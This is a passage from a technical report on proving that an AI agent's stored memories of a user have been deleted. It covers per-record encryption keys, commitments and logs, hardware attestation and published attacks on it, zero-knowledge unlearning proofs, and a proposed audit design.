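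When the model summarised whole sessions, with some earlier memories in its context, f averaged 181.5, and deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the derived memories. When it wrote facts from windows of four messages, f was 3.8, and the same deletion destroyed 3.8%. In tests with a smaller model, the short windows also gave better answers. A provider that prefers long summaries can have the model rewrite the lost ones from the surviving messages. Rewriting them raised the score for answers from 13.8 to 27.9, roughly its level before any deletion.

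Linera protects against someone who steals the storage after the deletion, but only if nobody copied S beforehand. A dishonest provider could keep the old S, and an honest one might still have it in a nightly backup. The user can't check for either copy. She also has to delete every message that mentions the address, because each message has its own key.

### Commitments and deletion logs

A cryptographic commitment can also stop a provider from changing its account of what it stored. A commitment is a short code made from a message. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), the code must reveal nothing about the message (hiding), and nobody must be able to pass off a different message as the original later (binding).

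A plain hash is binding, but anyone can find a short message by trying every possibility, as with the house numbers in Alder Street. Even a nine-digit patient number has only a billion possible values, and a computer that tries ten million a second gets through them in 100 seconds. The provider therefore has to mix in a long random number r:

c = H(r, m)

where m is the message and c the commitment. An attacker who guesses m correctly can't confirm the guess without r, and a 256-bit r has far too many possible values to try. To open the commitment, its owner reveals r and m. If the user's phone chooses r and computes c itself, she can later prove which record a receipt refers to, and nobody else can. If she destroys r, the code becomes meaningless.

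A provider can chain such codes into an append-only log, in which each entry depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), c_i)

Changing or removing an old entry changes every later h, so anyone who saved a recent value will notice. The provider could still show one log to the user and another to the auditor, so the two should compare their latest values.

The log proves only that the provider recorded a deletion at a certain point in the sequence. The provider could still have kept the file. It can give stronger evidence by committing to its whole store after each change. If it sorts the records by tag before committing, it can prove that a tag is missing by showing that the tags on either side are now neighbours. That proves the address is not in the committed store. To conclude that the agent has forgotten it, the auditor also has to know that the agent uses no other store.

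### Hardware that reports which code is running

Trusted execution environments can supply part of that knowledge. The process by which one shows a distant user what it is running is called remote attestation, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. The processor loads the provider's program into an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays in the chip.
2. It computes a hash of the program, called the measurement. Any change to the program changes the measurement.
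3. The program creates a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for reading them. The private key never leaves the isolated area.
4. The user's phone sends a new random number, so that the provider can't answer with an old report.
5. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the public key and the random number. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
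6. The phone checks the certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with that of software that outsiders have inspected. If everything matches, it encrypts the address with the public key and sends it.

If the hardware is sound, the phone has now verified that only the inspected program can read the address. People still have to read the code to determine whether that program deletes it.

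An agent's memory soon outgrows the isolated area and has to be stored on ordinary disks, where the provider can watch and interfere. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opal* that a provider that sees which encrypted records a system fetches learns nearly as much as it would from reading the question, because the records resemble the question in meaning. Their system therefore reads a fixed number of encrypted blocks for every request and keeps moving the blocks around, so the provider can't tell which memory the agent needed. It answers a question in 2.27 seconds on average, about twice as fast as a baseline that loads the user's whole memory into the isolated area each time.

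A provider could undo a deletion more directly by restoring last week's disk contents, and the program would find the address there, correctly encrypted. In *Opal*, the user's device holds a secret key and a counter that only goes up, and the program rejects any stored state that doesn't match the current count. But Lin and colleagues note in their survey of personal agents that when *Opal* expires a record, summaries of it remain stored separately, so *Opal* would still need something like Linera's linked keys.

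### Apple's service that keeps nothing

The best-documented commercial use of these ideas avoids the problem of memory by deleting each request after answering it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's account of a service it introduced in 2024, describes servers that handle requests from phones using language models too large to run on the phone itself. Apple promises that no user data remains "in any form" after the server answers and that its own staff can't see the data even during processing.

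Several parts of the design support this promise. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and only predefined, audited logs and metrics can leave them. Each server generates new random encryption keys for its data volume at every restart and never saves them, so a restart destroys the key to anything a bug left on the disk. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

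Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in an append-only log, and phones send data only to servers whose attested measurement appears in that log. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, provides research tools, and pays people who find flaws. But it has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may send data to servers running software that no outsider has yet read.

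In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits considers the design far better than many existing ones. But the firm points out that Apple can keep its promise of no retention only if it uses the servers solely to answer requests, which is the only use Apple mentions. If Apple also trained models on the requests, the models would retain some of the data.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new servers use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, and that Apple still controls the software. In addition to relying on the processors' isolation, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

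Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can offer inspectable deletion to a very large number of users. It is much simpler than a personal agent, though, because the server doesn't need to keep anything between requests.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs the report, and researchers have broken several kinds of chip since 2025. That year, a team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros to build. The device sits between a server's memory modules and their slots, as does the one used in another attack, TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the shortcut in memory encryption that both attacks exploit: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Fixing this would require new hardware.

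In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and used it to extract the keys that Intel machines with fully up-to-date security use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, a provider can run any program on an unprotected computer and still produce a valid report that the program is isolated. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work outside any protection, and extracted signing keys from a protected machine on a recent AMD processor.

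Intel promised no fix in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which maintains the company's position that attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigations.

That position makes sense for a hospital that rents servers and trusts the cloud company to keep them physically secure. An auditor checking deletion may not be able to rely on the same trust, because the company under suspicion may own the building where the servers are kept. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain projects that had adopted the hardware specifically to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

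In a later attack, *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that makes writes to a server's memory disappear, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were new. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's platform. Erasing a person's address from memory is also a write, so the device could in principle leave the address in place after the program has finished erasing it. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), but a dishonest provider would have both.

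XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD processors that uses only software and needs no physical access. It lets whoever controls the server read and change protected memory, or forge reports. An attacker may not need to compromise the server that the user checks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that an attacker can divert. The user's device verifies a genuine server and then encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

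The hardware is still useful despite these results. *TEE Anchor* points out that physical attacks are harder in guarded data centres, because someone has to install the device. A provider can also split the work as Apple has, with one company writing the software and another running the building. Reading a user's data would then probably require a conspiracy, a rogue technician or a software flaw. But a valid attestation report is strong evidence of deletion only if the auditor has reason to think nobody tampered with the machine.

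### Zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on special hardware. It lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For model weights, the statement is roughly "these new weights came from training on the committed data without the deleted records."

In *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the provider commits to the training data, the weights, and a list with one bit for each piece of data. A bit of 1 keeps the piece, and a bit of 0 replaces it with zeros wherever the training uses it. When a user asks for deletion, the provider changes the bits for the user's data to 0, trains again, and proves that every step followed the rules. The auditor doesn't learn the user's data, the weights, or how many bits changed. The same method can remove part of a record, such as a face in a photo.

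The proof also has to rule out forged training steps. Wang and colleagues select each batch with random numbers that outsiders can verify, so the provider can't choose substitutes. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, this cuts the number of batches a forger could search from about 3 × 10^23 to 103 in each pass through the data. The method can detect near-duplicates of the deleted record, but Wang and colleagues leave open what to do about them, because the duplicates may belong to someone else who wants to keep them in. The researchers also haven't proved how unlikely an approximate forgery becomes.

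The reported times are short, but the models are very small. On an ordinary computer, proving one training step with a batch of 50 took 0.37 seconds for a linear model with four inputs, and 0.94 seconds for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, or about 40 weights. Checking took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes long. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step of an eight-billion-weight language model would take about six years. Faster hardware and newer proof systems would help, but training takes many thousands of steps.

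*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) saves time by proving a computation simpler than training. A company has sent a model to people's phones, and each phone has adapted it to its owner's data. The company later wants the model on every phone to forget certain training examples, so it publishes a list of weights to set to zero. Each phone does so, adjusts the remaining weights by a fixed formula to protect what the model learned from the owner's data, and proves that it followed the instructions without showing the company its adapted model.

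They tested this on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights:

| | Before unlearning | ZK-APEX | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data to forget | 89.5% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy on the owner's data | 81.0% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| Time to prove | – | 2 hours | about 2,900 years (estimate) |
| Size of the proof | – | 401.5 MB | about 300 TB (estimate) |

The two-hour proof needed 0.7 GB of memory, and checking it took ten minutes. On a language model with 125 million weights, the method cut accuracy on the data to be forgotten from 65.3% to 61.8%, close to the 61.5% that retraining gave. However, the published proving times are for the image classifier.

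An accepted proof shows that the phone carried out the procedure, but Maheri and colleagues note that "Semantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee". They measured forgetting separately, by comparing the result with retraining. Fine-tuning might still restore what the procedure hid, as it has with other methods that adjust trained weights. The old weights may also remain on the phone, because the proof doesn't cover erasing them. It requires only that any later use refer to the new weights, which someone has to enforce.

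Enforcing deletion for a commercial agent would require linking the unlearning proof to a proof that each reply came from the new weights. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that connected proofs across the whole path from data to replies. A provider could instead retrain inside a trusted execution environment, which would take far less computation but would again depend on trusting the hardware.

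### Filling a device with random data

For a small device, an auditor can prove erasure by leaving no room for the old data. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed this in 2010 for embedded devices such as sensors. The auditor sends as much new random data as the device has memory, and the device has to send it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps s bits of its old contents must discard s bits of the new data and guess them later. It succeeds with probability

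2^(−s)

A device that keeps 40 bits of old data, about five letters, has roughly a one in a trillion chance of passing the check. To save time, the device can return a short code computed from all the random data instead of the data itself. Computing the code requires a key that arrives last, so the device can't compute it early and throw the data away.

The auditor must know exactly how much memory the device has and must stop it from communicating with anything else during the test, or the device could store the random data elsewhere. Both conditions can be met for a household robot that its owner is about to sell, and perhaps for the sealed machine in which an inventor's secret was on offer, but the test doesn't suit a cloud provider. Sending ten terabytes at ten gigabits a second would take a tolerable 2.2 hours, but the test would wipe all the other customers' data on the disk, and the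 provider could have copied the address to another disk the day before.

Quantum physics offers the only known way to rule out copying, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In encryption with certified deletion, the sender encodes a message in quantum particles. The recipient can measure them in a way that destroys the message and produces results that the sender can check. A recipient who returns the right results can't read the message later, even after obtaining the key. But this works only for messages that nobody has read. An agent that needs an address for an order form has to turn it into ordinary text, which the agent can then copy. Schlegel and Sun observe that programs that run once and then destroy their secrets are possible in theory with quantum methods, but that practical versions need trusted execution environments.

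### One audit for one agent

The methods cover different gaps, so a provider could combine them. The audit below uses attested code, a key for each record, a log of which memories came from which, deletion receipts and planted canaries. It is this report's own construction, and no published system appears to include all five parts.

Suppose a user writes to her agent in June, "I've been diagnosed with epilepsy. Please find me a neurologist." Before sending the message, her phone checks the attestation report against software that outsiders have inspected. It then encrypts the message and sends it to the isolated program, which gives the message its own tag and key, as in Linera. When the model summarizes four messages, including this one, the program records the link and derives the summary's key from the message's key. It does the same for embeddings. Only ciphertext reaches the provider's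 disks. The secret state S stays in the isolated program, except for an encrypted copy that the program saves to disk and ties to a counter on her phone, so the provider can't restore an old copy. When the agent emails a clinic, the program records the recipient.

In September she asks the agent to forget the diagnosis. The program shows her which messages it found, and she confirms. It removes their keys from S, raises the counter and signs a receipt containing the time, the measurement of the code and a randomised commitment to the tags. The receipt goes into an append-only log, and her phone keeps the random number that opens the commitment. Any transcript the provider has to keep for investigators needs its own key and deletion date, and the receipt should list the transcript.

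Without ever seeing the diagnosis, the auditor reads the code, compares their copy of the log with users' copies, and plants canaries in 300 accounts. The rest of the audit assumes that the hardware is sound and the links are complete, but a canary that reappears after deletion would show that something has failed even if every report looked valid. If none reappears, the failure rate for ordinary deletions is probably below about 1%.

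| Where the diagnosis was | After the deletion | Evidence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Message, summary and embedding | Unreadable | Receipt and attestation |
| Encrypted backup from July | Unreadable | Receipt and attestation |
| Email to the clinic | Still there | Name of the recipient |
| Model trained on July's transcripts | Still in the weights | None without a proof of retraining |
| Copy that the program did not record | Still there | None, unless a canary exposes a similar copy |

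Destroying the keys does nothing to the clinic's copy of the email, so the program can only tell her whom to ask.

For the weights, the realistic option is to keep transcripts out of training. The inspected code could have no way to send them there, and the auditor could confirm this by reading it. If training has already happened, a zero-knowledge proof for a model of that size is not currently feasible. Retraining can also leak information. Lin and colleagues describe research in which comparing a model's answers from before and after unlearning revealed more about who was in the training data than the original model did alone. A provider can prevent this by making the answers less precise, but some audits of unlearning need that precision.

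Unrecorded copies are probably the most likely failure when the provider is honest. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to Mem0, they found by reading the code that Mem0 kept a second, unencrypted database of raw messages and past versions of each memory. Its delete command wrote the text of the deleted memory into that database. Their connecting software now keeps that history only in working memory. An agent that can save files or call outside tools can leave copies in many more places. The attested program would have to control all of them, which would give the auditor more code to read.

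Records other than receipts can also reveal what the user deleted. Linera stores the links between memories unencrypted because it needs them to compute keys, so a thief can see that a deleted message existed and how many copies came from it. If the log also shows that the agent emailed a neurology clinic two minutes after that message arrived, the thief can guess roughly what it said. The program could encrypt the links and recipients, and release all receipts once a day in batches of a fixed size. *Opal*'s fixed pattern of reads would hide which records a deletion touches, but not when requests happen or whether they store or retrieve something. A provider could therefore still notice that the user reorganised her stored memories the day before a job interview.
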